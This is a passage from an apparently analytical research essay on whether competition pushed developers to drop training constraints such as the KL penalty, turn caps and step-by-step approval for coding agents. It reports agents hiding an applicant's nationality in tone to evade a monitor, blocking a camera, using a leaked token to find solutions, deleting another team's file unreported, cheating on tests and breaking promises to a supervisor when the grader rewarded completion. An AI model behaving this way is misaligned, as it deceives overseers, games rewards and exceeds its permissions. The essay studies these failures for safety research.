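Developers may drop the KL penalty because of competition, but also because it requires a second model, a frozen copy of the one being trained. *Kimi K2* (2025) has a trillion parameters, so at two bytes per parameter the copy takes up 2 terabytes, enough to fill 25 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. *Kimi K3* (2026) has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its copy would take up 5.6 terabytes. The developer also has to run every attempt through the copy to obtain its probabilities.

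A frozen copy of the model takes up significant memory, but probably not enough to be decisive for a large developer. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer's records, and a frozen copy adds roughly an eighth to that. *DeepSeek-V4* describes keeping the weights of more than ten teachers in central storage and loading them only when needed, and a developer that can do this could handle one reference policy the same way. Zhipu also ran teacher models in its final stage, and Cursor kept a KL term while training a model with 1.04 trillion parameters. None of the reports in the table gives memory as the reason for leaving out a fixed reference policy, though it might well be the reason for a small laboratory.

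Asynchronous training makes the penalty harder to compute correctly. Shah and colleagues explain that the usual ways of adding it all give biased results when an older version of the model generated the attempts. Correcting for the whole attempt becomes very noisy when attempts are long. DeepSeek corrects token by token, which avoids much of this noise but corrects a narrower quantity. A developer training agents on long tasks therefore has a technical reason to distrust the penalty, regardless of what its rivals do.

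Asynchronous training may have discouraged some developers from using the KL penalty, but it cannot explain the one removal for which Zhipu gave a reason. Zhipu dropped the penalty in GLM-5's reasoning stage, which was entirely on-policy, meaning that the current model generated the attempts it learned from. Cursor also kept a KL term for Composer 2, even though that run was highly asynchronous.

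A simpler explanation is that the penalty didn't improve anything developers measured. Lambert shows a training run of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 without the penalty. Over about a million attempts, the reward rose while the model's divergence from the original increased and then levelled off unevenly, which Lambert calls healthy. Lambert also cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find those closest to the original model. If training already keeps the model fairly close to the original, a penalty may add little.

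That is less reassuring when the reward favours the wrong behaviour. In the shop example, every policy that earns the highest reward keeps going, so finding the closest one doesn't help.

Lambert also argues that training needs less regularization when the reward comes from a check such as a correct answer or a passing test, because such checks are much harder to exploit than a learned model of human preferences. This applies better to *DAPO* than to coding agents, which can sometimes find the answer in their environment. At one point, the sandboxes for *K2-Horizon* contained an access token that also opened the team's private repositories, where agents could find solutions to their tasks. The team describes this as an oversight. A KL penalty might not have stopped agents from using the token, but such accidents weaken the case for treating automatic checks as safe.

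Some developers may also have copied a recipe that already lacked the penalty. GLM-5's reasoning stage uses the same clipping limits as *DAPO*, 20% and 28%, and *K2-Horizon* cites *DAPO* for its method of selecting tasks. Neither fact proves that the developer also copied *DAPO*'s decision to drop the KL penalty. But *K2-Horizon* mentions dropping the penalty in the same sentence as the default optimizer, as though this were now an ordinary setting that needs no justification.

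### Faster improvement and higher rank

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, months before *DAPO* dropped the KL penalty, so competition on coding benchmarks already existed. But *DAPO*'s goal was to beat DeepSeek on AIME, a mathematics benchmark, and its first figure shows its score passing DeepSeek's. This counts against the idea that agentic leaderboards started the trend, though competition for scores of some kind could still have done so.

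Zhipu is the strongest candidate for having dropped the KL penalty to compete on benchmarks. *GLM-5* includes SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench among the eight benchmarks in its first figure, and says the model ranks first among open models in two arenas where people vote on answers. Zhipu clearly cared about rank, and it also reported removing the KL penalty, which slowed improvement in training.

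These two facts still don't show that one caused the other. Suppose a run takes 1,250 steps with the penalty to reach a level it would reach in 1,000 without it. A developer with a fixed launch date would stop at 1,000 steps either way, so keeping the penalty would lower its score. A developer with no launch date and no rivals could train for all 1,250 steps and reach the same score, but it would spend a quarter more on computing power. Both would want to accelerate improvement, so Zhipu's sentence is consistent with either situation.

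Learning faster also raises the final score only if the run is still improving when it ends. The search specialist in *K2-Horizon* stopped improving after about 20 of its 40 steps. In a run like that, reaching the plateau sooner would save money without raising the score, unless the penalty also lowered the plateau. *GLM-5* doesn't report whether its reasoning stage was still improving when Zhipu stopped it.

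Comparing rivals gives somewhat better evidence on whether competition forced developers to drop the penalty. If it did, developers that compete on the same benchmarks should all have dropped it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all release open-weight models, and both Moonshot and Zhipu compare theirs directly with DeepSeek-V3.2, yet DeepSeek kept the penalty in its objective. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* gives scores of 73.1% on SWE-bench Verified and 46.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 76.8% and 50.8% for Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 scored higher, as one would expect if the penalty lowered scores, but the models also differ in size, data and age, so the gap is almost no evidence of the penalty's effect.

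Composer 2, by contrast, shows that a developer can keep some form of the KL penalty and still announce a competitive score. In Cursor's harness, it scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, ahead of GLM-5 at 59.6% and its base model, Kimi K2.5, at 47.3%. It also led both on SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor had trained the model further on code and in the same harness, so its lead doesn't measure the effect of the KL penalty. Cursor may feel less pressure from public benchmarks than the other developers, since it sells a coding product and argues that these benchmarks correlate only loosely with usefulness.

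This variation shows that competition doesn't force developers to drop the penalty, though it may still tip the decision for some of them. The developers that kept it weren't necessarily resisting pressure for the sake of safety. DeepSeek adjusts the penalty according to performance, Cursor presents it as regularization, and none of the reports in the table defends it as a way to preserve deference. Any protection the penalty gave to deference would have been a side effect, which a developer could lose without deciding to trade safety for benchmark rank.

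The definition of displacement also requires that the developer would otherwise have kept the penalty. There is no sign of this for *K2-Horizon*, and *DAPO*'s argument for dropping the penalty would apply equally to a team with no competitors. Moonshot's report gives no reason for leaving out a fixed reference. Zhipu's stated motive is equally consistent with competition and with an ordinary wish to save resources.

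Competition could still have influenced developers that never chose to trade the KL penalty for a higher score. If a recipe spreads because it produced a high score, later developers may adopt all of its settings, including those that nobody tested separately. *K2-Horizon* could then lack a KL penalty partly because of earlier competition that its developers took no part in. To test this, researchers would need to know why each recipe spread and whether a version with a well-implemented KL penalty would have scored as well. *DAPO* could have provided part of this evidence by adding a row for such a version to its results table.

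## Horizon limits: what they cost and whether any were displaced

Turn caps, discounting and step-by-step approval protect against different failures, and caps and discounting can make an agent less likely to ask for permission.

### Caps on turns and tokens

A cap sets the agent's *turn budget*, the maximum number of actions in one attempt. The agent gets no reward for a plan that needs more turns, but it can plan as freely as before within the budget. A budget of 20 turns would stop the shop agent from copying a database password on turn 3 and using it on turn 30, but the agent could still learn to copy the password and use it two turns later. A cap on tokens works the same way but counts text instead of actions.

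A tight turn limit also discourages the agent from asking questions. If it uses a turn to ask the engineer something and then runs out of turns, it gets no reward. An attempt that skips the question may finish in time, and training will then favour skipping questions.

### Discounting

Discounting multiplies a reward by a fixed factor for every step of delay. At a factor of 0.95, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 8% of its value (0.95⁵⁰), and one 200 steps away counts for about 0.004%. At 0.99, the same rewards count for 61% and 13%.

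With a discount factor of 0.95, copying the password 27 steps before the reward would still earn a quarter of the full credit. Discounting works better when the agent has to give up an early reward to pursue a long scheme. Coding agents rarely face that choice, because they usually get their only reward at the end, and discounting favours the shortest route to it. Suppose the shop agent can pass the test with a proper fix in 50 steps or with a forbidden change to the production database in 20. Without discounting, the two routes are worth the same. At 0.95, the database change is worth 0.36 and the proper fix 0.08.

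Several recent training recipes do not discount later rewards. In the agentic stage of *GLM-5*, Zhipu weights every step of an attempt equally, using the attempt's reward minus the average for the task, however far the step is from the end. For the terminal agent in *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) at Tencent instead trained with a second network that estimates how well an attempt is going. They set the discount factor to 1, so a late reward also counts in full.

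### Step-by-step approval

Farquhar and colleagues call their strict horizon limit MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Training chooses each action to maximise the sum of two quantities:

immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The overseer gives its approval without seeing how the attempt turns out, so neither quantity depends on what the agent does later.

A developer can also choose a middle option and reward the agent for what happens in the next few steps, then rely on approval for anything later. Rewards before the cut-off get a high weight and those after it get none, whereas a discount reduces the weight gradually.

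Because MONA can't prevent harm that fits into a single step, Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps safely smaller than any action that could do unacceptable damage. That is difficult for a coding agent, because one command can delete a database. The agent also benefits from misleading the overseer about its current step. MONA training gives a model no reason to use bad habits it may have learned elsewhere, but it doesn't necessarily remove them.

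### What MONA cost in its experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests and then code to satisfy them. They told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. Under ordinary training, the model earned a higher reward than under MONA but did worse on a separate set of good tests that it had not written.

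The agent trained with MONA therefore scored higher than the one trained ordinarily in this experiment, if the separate tests are the benchmark. SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench also grade agents with tests written by someone else, so training that teaches an agent to weaken its own tests wouldn't raise its launch score. MONA's advantage depends on the agent being able to influence its reward during training. If the training tests are sound and the agent can't change them, an ordinarily trained agent has less to exploit, and more of what it learns by planning ahead is real skill.

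In the second experiment, an agent had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Ordinary training taught the agent to covertly signal the applicant's nationality through its tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The same change had no effect on the MONA agent, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality. The MONA agent scored lower than the ordinarily trained agent, but it could have earned the extra points only by breaking the rule.

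Both of these tasks had just two steps, so a turn cap could not have prevented the cheating without making them impossible. Even a very tight cap is therefore a poor substitute for MONA.

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole for a reward of 1 each, minus 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the game when it sees the first box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The fully myopic agent pushed in one box, as intended. When noise was added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise there was a horizon at which it succeeded without blocking the camera. A developer with a mediocre overseer might therefore do better with a moderate horizon than with full myopia. However, this agent was a table of values, and the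 grid is very different from a software project.

This protection is easily lost. In a further test, the researchers used a frozen model's decision on the rewritten loan application as the approval, instead of an overseer's judgment. The agent began hiding nationality in its tone again, because this influenced the frozen model. Rating a coding agent's step by letting another model finish the job and running the tests would be convenient, but it would bring back the problem that MONA is meant to solve.

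Real approval would require an overseer to judge every turn. T1 updates its model on 512 attempts at a time, so if each had 50 turns, the overseer would have to make 25,600 judgements per update. Farquhar and colleagues allow AI models to make these judgements, so the number is manageable, but the method then depends on how well those models recognise a good step.

### Tight turn budgets

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how training changes an agent's performance under different turn budgets. They trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on programming with repeated feedback, software tool calls, database queries and a grid puzzle called FrozenLake. The full budget ranged from 10 turns for programming to 70 for the puzzle. A task counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded.

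Training raised the larger model's programming score from 56.8% to 66.5% when the model had its full budget of turns. With a quarter of those turns, the trained model solved only 31.5% of the tasks, while the original model solved 42.8%. The training helped only when the agent had enough turns.

Zhu and colleagues stopped attempts partway through and had both versions of the 4-billion-parameter model choose the next action 16 times from the same position. They scored programming actions by how many tests the code passed, and FrozenLake actions by calculating the best possible continuation. The trained version chose better on average in only 46.8% of the programming positions and 42.8% of the FrozenLake positions. During training on programming, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

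The trained model did better than the original model after mistakes. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just before the comparison, the trained model chose better in 67.3% of the programming positions and 65.7% of the FrozenLake ones. It was also more likely to finish the task from there. In programming, it recovered 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the original model.

An agent that has learned to recover from mistakes has less need to avoid them. This is harmless in a sandbox, where a mistake wastes a few turns, but the shop agent may not be able to recover a table it has deleted. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about financial and database operations. But they measure quality by progress on the task, so an action that breaks a user's limit could score well. The study therefore gives reason to worry about careless agents, but only indirectly about disobedient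 ones.

They also compared the two versions on Terminal-Bench. The original model gave each of the trained model's actions almost as high a probability as one of its own. But the small differences added up, and by the end of a successful attempt, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for everything the agent had written reached about 228. A KL penalty that sums these differences over the whole attempt with β = 0.005 would subtract about 1.1, which is more than the entire reward for passing. A penalty averaged over tokens wouldn't grow in this way. Still, a developer that lengthens its training attempts may find that its KL penalty now outweighs the reward, which gives it a reason to weaken the penalty regardless of what its rivals do.

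### Mixed budgets and the score cost of a cap

Zhu and colleagues propose a simple remedy, which they call BudgetMix. For each training task, they pick a budget at random from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full number of turns. The agent knows how many turns it has left and gets no reward if it runs out. These are the programming results for the larger model, trained with GRPO:

| Model | 25% of turns | 50% | 75% | 100% |
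|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.8% | 51.6% | 54.6% | 56.8% |
| Trained with the full budget | 31.5% | 54.5% | 60.8% | 66.5% |
| Trained with mixed budgets | 45.5% | 59.8% | 64.6% | 66.8% |

The pattern was similar for the other tasks and for two other training methods. Training with mixed budgets scored an average of 7.5 points higher than full-budget training when the agent had a quarter of its turns, and 1.3 points higher when it had all of them. With all turns available, it scored higher in 22 of 24 comparisons and at most 0.3 points lower in the other two. On programming, the quality of individual steps stayed level or rose slightly during training.

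Limiting turns in most of the training did not lower scores on these tasks. But a tenth of the tasks allowed the full number of turns, so the agent could still practise long attempts. The study didn't test a permanent cap, which would remove that practice. The tasks were also short by the standards of coding agents, the models were small, and launch scores usually count single attempts rather than the best of eight.

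A developer could adopt mixed budgets purely for performance, but this would do little to make its agents more deferential. Training still rewards an agent for copying a password it will use 27 steps later when the budget is large, and penalises it for using a turn to ask a question when the budget is small. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how often their agents asked for anything.

The same study suggests that rewarding single steps may help less when their value has to be estimated. In FrozenLake, where a program can calculate the exact value of each move, rewarding good moves made the agent much more reliable under tight budgets. In the tool-calling task, where nobody can calculate these values, two methods that estimate each step's credit did about as well as ordinary GRPO. A developer using MONA on real software would also have to work without exact values. MONA tolerated noisy approval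 on its grid, but neither study shows how accurate the approval would have to be for a long coding task.

### Longer attempts in 2025 and 2026

The history of SWE-rebench, a leaderboard that tests agents on recently published software problems, shows roughly how quickly attempts grew longer. In 2025 the leaderboard stopped every agent after 80 steps. SWE-rebench (2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-4.6 hit this limit about twice as often as GLM-4.5. In February 2026 the maintainers removed the limit, explaining that new models no longer got stuck in endless loops and that it had become "just a hindrance, not a protection". By then, Qwen3-Coder-Next was averaging about 154 turns per problem and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 84.

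The limit was meant to prevent wasted computation, not to guard against disobedient agents. It lowered scores less than one might expect. When the maintainers doubled it to 160 steps for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort in September 2025, the score rose from 36.3% to 38.3%, or about one more task in fifty. Average attempts had not yet grown past 80 steps. Other evaluators also set generous limits. Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens of uncached text in its runs of SWE-bench Verified.

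A limit during testing doesn't constrain training, but training attempts also grew longer. Zhipu raised the maximum context, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, from 128,000 tokens for GLM-4.5 to about 200,000 for its successor. *GLM-5* reports that examples in the first, imitative stage of post-training could be up to 202,752 tokens long, which is room for about 100 turns if each adds 2,000 tokens. Its description of the agentic stage doesn't give a cap on turns or tokens, but it does say that Zhipu discarded an attempt if the model had changed too much since the attempt began. Zhipu adopted this rule to keep training stable, and it removes long attempts most often.

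Cursor found a way around the context limit. In the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, an agent that is running out of space summarizes its work and continues from the summary, several times if necessary. The final reward applies to everything the agent wrote, including the summaries, so an early step can earn credit for a result that comes long after the step has dropped out of the agent's context. If the shop agent noted the password in its summary, training would reinforce the note as well.

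Cursor also penalises attempts for their length, counting the agent's turns, tool calls and tokens. For a combined length x, the penalty is

((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where k and q set how sharply the curve flattens. The cost of a little extra length is (1 + kx)^(−q). With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for instance, it falls from 1 at the start to 0.1 when x reaches 99. Cursor wanted quick answers to easy requests without discouraging long work on hard ones. As a safeguard against long schemes this would be the wrong way round, because the penalty is weakest where the attempt is longest.

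Other developers wrote recipes specifically for long tasks. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters to plan trips, with a cap of 30,000 tokens. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter agent to reproduce research papers, which takes roughly ten times as many turns as a task from SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench 2.0. T1's attempts could exceed 300 turns.

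| Recipe | Limit on training attempts | Treatment of attempts that are too long or slow | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GLM-5*, February 2026 | 202,752 tokens in the imitative stage, none given for the agentic stage | Discarded if the model has changed too much | Stability |
| Wu and colleagues, March 2026 | 30,000 tokens | Left out of the update | Stability |
| *Composer 2 Technical Report*, March 2026 | Summaries extend the context, with a penalty on length | Kept in the update | Speed for users |
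| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Time limits that rise in stages | Stopped and graded unfinished | Full tasks can take over 12 hours |
| Yang and colleagues, September 2026 | Over 300 turns possible | The slowest 48 of 560 cut off | Time per update |

How developers treat overlong attempts affects what the agent learns. BudgetMix counts them as failures, which teaches the agent to finish sooner. Wu and colleagues instead left them out of the update because they can make training unstable. The agent then can't earn a reward by going past the cap, but it doesn't learn to avoid doing so either.

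Liu and colleagues come closest to reporting how much a longer horizon improves performance. They first trained their agent on pieces of very long attempts by a stronger model. This raised its average number of turns from 115 to 733 and its score on PaperBench, a benchmark of paper reproduction, from 38.6 to 55.9. Reinforcement learning with gradually longer time limits then added another 6.7 points. The longer limits may account for only part of that last gain, since reinforcement learning could have improved the agent even with a fixed limit.

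Yang and colleagues had a reason to want shorter attempts. Their reward grows by a twentieth for each check the agent passes, and in experiments with a smaller model, the agent kept prolonging its attempts to pass more checks. They watched the number of turns closely in the main run and didn't see this happen. They don't connect their worry about runaway length with deference anywhere in their account.

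### Whether any developer gave up a horizon limit for rank

None of the five recipes in the table presents its limit as a safety measure. Liu and colleagues explain that attempts of more than 12 hours make ordinary training infeasible. Yang and colleagues cut off the slowest attempts because every update would otherwise wait for them. If these developers raise their limits when they get faster hardware, that isn't displacement, because they give up nothing they wanted to keep. Nothing suggests that any of them capped attempts to keep an agent deferential and then raised the cap to compete.

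Raising a cap could still remove some accidental protection. An agent limited to 20 turns cannot learn a 30-turn scheme, even if the cap was set for other reasons. The loss is probably small, since the agents in the loan experiment needed only two steps to cheat.

Competition could also have stopped developers from adopting a limit, and MONA is the obvious candidate. Its inventors work at Google DeepMind, which publishes benchmark scores when it launches models, and they tested MONA on one of the company's models. They acknowledge that it will almost by definition earn less reward than ordinary training, which a developer worried about its benchmark rank would find unattractive.

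In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA yet, because the risks were still limited. They recommended better monitoring instead, except when a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust its monitor to catch them. Coding agents have since deleted at least two companies' production databases. Using an agent with that kind of access is no longer low-stakes, so the advice is a weaker reason to do without MONA in late 2026 than it was when they wrote it. However, those deletions were obvious, and the case for MONA is based on schemes that nobody notices.

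Training with step-by-step approval could lower a coding agent's score enough to deter a developer from using it. T1 scored 49.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 before reinforcement learning and 64.0% after it, a gain of 14.6 points. If training with step-by-step approval had produced only two thirds of that gain, the score would have been about 5 points lower. By the earlier calculation, a loss of that size reduces a developer's chance of being no more than 5 points behind an otherwise equal rival from 96% to 50%. The two-thirds figure is a guess, and the test-writing experiment shows that step-by-step approval could even raise scores. To find out, someone would have to train the same agent with and without it and compare the scores on tests the agent can't influence.

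Benchmarks also discourage a simpler kind of approval, in which the agent asks a person before it acts. SWE-rebench reports that Claude Code, Codex and a third coding agent, Junie, sometimes ask a question or wait for confirmation, and that an automated run may then end without any change to the code. In November 2025, Claude Code failed one or two of 47 tasks because it tried to get a user's approval or use a forbidden web tool. This lowered its score by 2 to 4 points, although the web tool may account for some of the loss. The maintainers now run several of these agents with settings that let them act without confirmation. A developer can do the same when measuring its own launch scores, so it doesn't have to train the agent to stop asking.

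### Customers who want longer tasks

Developers would have had reason to train for longer attempts even without leaderboards. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, programmers increasingly have agents handle long-running commands, monitor experiments and analyze data. In the benchmark Cursor builds from its engineers' work with agents, the median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual version. Tasks in the latest edition of Cursor's benchmark change more than twice as many lines as those in the first. Yang and colleagues also start by observing that people are using agents for longer work.

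These statements come from companies that build such agents, and Cursor's engineers may not be typical customers. But a developer that cared only about SWE-bench Verified would have little reason to prepare its agent for changes 20 times larger than the benchmark requires. On this evidence, demand explains Cursor's long training attempts better than competition on SWE-bench does.

Competition on other benchmarks is harder to rule out, because benchmarks have also been getting longer. Liu and colleagues say they tailored their training to PaperBench. Yang and colleagues report a score of 27.9% on a long-horizon version of Terminal-Bench. *GLM-5* reports first place among open models on Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, with a final balance of $4,432. Such benchmarks exist partly because customers want agents that can work for a long time,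 so a developer that trains for them may be responding to both customers and rivals.

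## Evidence from developers that do not publish their training objectives

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make most of the models at the top of the coding leaderboards, and none of them appears to have published the training objective for a current model. Evidence about whether these companies dropped a constraint therefore has to come from their models' behaviour, what they have given up for safety, and what their employees say.

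### What the system cards cover

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Google's equivalents are shorter, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* describes them as simple overviews of a model's design and evaluation.

System cards deal mainly with how a model behaves after training. Six days after publishing its card, OpenAI revised the alignment section to explain which of its tests it had built after training. It added that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. It also rewrote a section on *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how a grader will score or reward it. An earlier Anthropic card has sections on reward hacking and on a review of the training data. These sections can show that training taught a model something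 unwanted, but a reader can't use them to identify which term in the objective was responsible.

To test the claim about constraints, developers would have to publish much more detail. For the KL penalty, they would have to give its strength, its reference policy and any resets. For horizon limits, they would have to give the turn budget and discount factor used in training, and say whether an overseer judged single steps before seeing the outcome. They would also have to say how much of the reward comes from passing tests, and whether an agent can earn any of it by stopping to ask a question. None of this appears to be public for GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4.

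Withholding a training objective is weak evidence of whether a developer kept or dropped its training constraints. A company that hides its training methods from rivals has as much reason to hide that it kept a KL penalty as that it dropped one.

In research, OpenAI built a set of realistic conversations to measure and train traits such as honesty and *corrigibility*, or openness to correction, which is close to deference. It used a small amount of this material in a realistic reinforcement learning setup. The resulting model did better on most of more than 50 independent benchmarks than a model trained with the same computing power but without the material. The conversations covered fields such as health, law and engineering, so they differ from the work of a coding agent with access to a database. But the result suggests that a developer can reward deference directly instead of relying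 on a constraint that might not preserve it. It doesn't establish that OpenAI trains its released models this way.

### Cheating rates and Terminal-Bench scores

In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

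That agent did free up space, so it failed at deference more than at the task. Gray Swan counts both crossing a boundary and tampering with the scorer as cheating. Its cheating rates therefore cover more than reward hacking in the narrow sense, which makes them more useful here.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
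| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

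Small differences in this table mean little. An agent that cheated on only one of the 25 scenarios would average 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs on that scenario, and 4% if it cheated in all of them. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 could therefore come from a single scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% is equivalent to cheating every time on about 16 scenarios, so its gap to the other two is too large to come from just one.

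Two of these models have Terminal-Bench scores for exactly the same model version. Opus 5.5 leads the official Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard with 64.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 89.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to Google's launch table, which Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* reproduces. The two scores aren't comparable because version 4.0 is much harder, but each model came first in its own table, and one cheats about 15 times as often as the other. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the closest available score is the earlier GPT-6 Astra's 58.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

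Gemini 3.8 Flash only partly supports the fear about launch scores. It led Claude Opus 5 by 0.3 points and GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.6 on Terminal-Bench. That lead is not statistically meaningful, since one of the 89 tasks is worth 1.1 points and the standard error of a single run at this level is about 3.3 points. Vellum, which sells tools for building AI applications, still calls the result the most consequential number in the launch. Gemini 3.8 Flash also cheats more than any other model in Gray Swan's test. But the two rivals scored almost the same, so whatever made it cheat so often can't have been necessary for a score of that size, unless the rivals cheat as much.

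Even a full set of scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Neon, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash couldn't establish what causes cheating. Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders. If scores and cheating were unrelated, the two rankings would still have a 1 in 120 chance of matching exactly, and a 1 in 24 chance of either matching exactly or differing by one swap of adjacent models. Any weaker agreement could plausibly be chance. Two of the five models also come from Google and probably share much of their training. If higher-scoring models did cheat more, the reason might only be that more capable models find more loopholes.

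Comparing models from one company is more informative, because the company faces the same rivals each time. Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so competition alone can't explain the difference. OpenAI's record also changed a great deal within 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that the evaluator METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. A few months later, GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of Gray Swan's runs. The tests differ, so these results don't show how far the rate fell, but OpenAI apparently reduced cheating while still competing to launch models.

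InternetUA reports that the worst performers also included open-weight models from Nvidia, Zhipu and Moonshot. Zhipu and Moonshot train agents without a KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy, which fits the idea that removing the penalty makes agents cheat. But the seven models that cheated least all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and outsiders don't know whether those companies use the penalty, so this comparison can't test the idea.

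### When cheating raises the score

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cheating on cybersecurity tasks, where a model searches for a hidden string of text within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. OpenAI's models became more capable across these three releases without cheating more. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested two of the four models in the same harness, where GPT-5.5 scored 73.2% and Opus 4.7 scored 68.5%. GPT-5.5 also cheated more than Opus 4.7 in AISI's tests, but by only 2.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.

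According to The Decoder, AISI concluded that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially affect how much a model cheats. This is consistent with the spread among Google's models and offers some support for the idea that training choices matter, though alignment training covers many things besides the two constraints.

Undetected cheating can directly raise a score. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. They cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt.

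A 15-point gap is a strong incentive. Honesty probably lowers the score by less than that, because a model that stops cheating can still solve some of the same tasks legitimately, as happened when Cursor blocked access to known fixes. Much of the improvement also came from the wording of the instructions, which a developer can change without retraining. A developer that audited its own launch runs and counted cheated passes as failures would publish a lower score without changing its training.

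### A model that learned to follow its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied *checkpoints*, or saved versions, of OpenAI's closed model o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was becoming a *reward-seeker*, a model whose behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

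It is hard to measure whether a model is seeking reward or trying to help its user, because both kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. To distinguish them, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs about what graders and users prefer. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy to believe the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style it believed the grader preferred, the checkpoint was putting the grader's preferences ahead of users'.

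The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither was better for the task. The two preferences had to conflict because, in earlier trials, a model that learned one party's preference tended to assume that others shared it. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

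Across 14 coding tests, the o3 checkpoints sided more with the grader as training went on, though the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. Comparisons between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little or not at all.

In another test, which is closer to deference, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing the task. Højmark and colleagues compared an early and a late checkpoint after changing what each believed about the grader.

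| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards completion multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by about 68 in the late one. But when the model believed that the grader rewards honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one. Training had therefore made the model's honesty depend more on the reward it expected. A shop agent like this would leave the production database alone if it believed the tests covered the database, but otherwise might not.

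The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it was exposed to the documents, and the early checkpoint broke its promise far more often before exposure than after either set. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made both checkpoints more honest overall. The difference in rates between the two beliefs is therefore more reliable than the individual rates.

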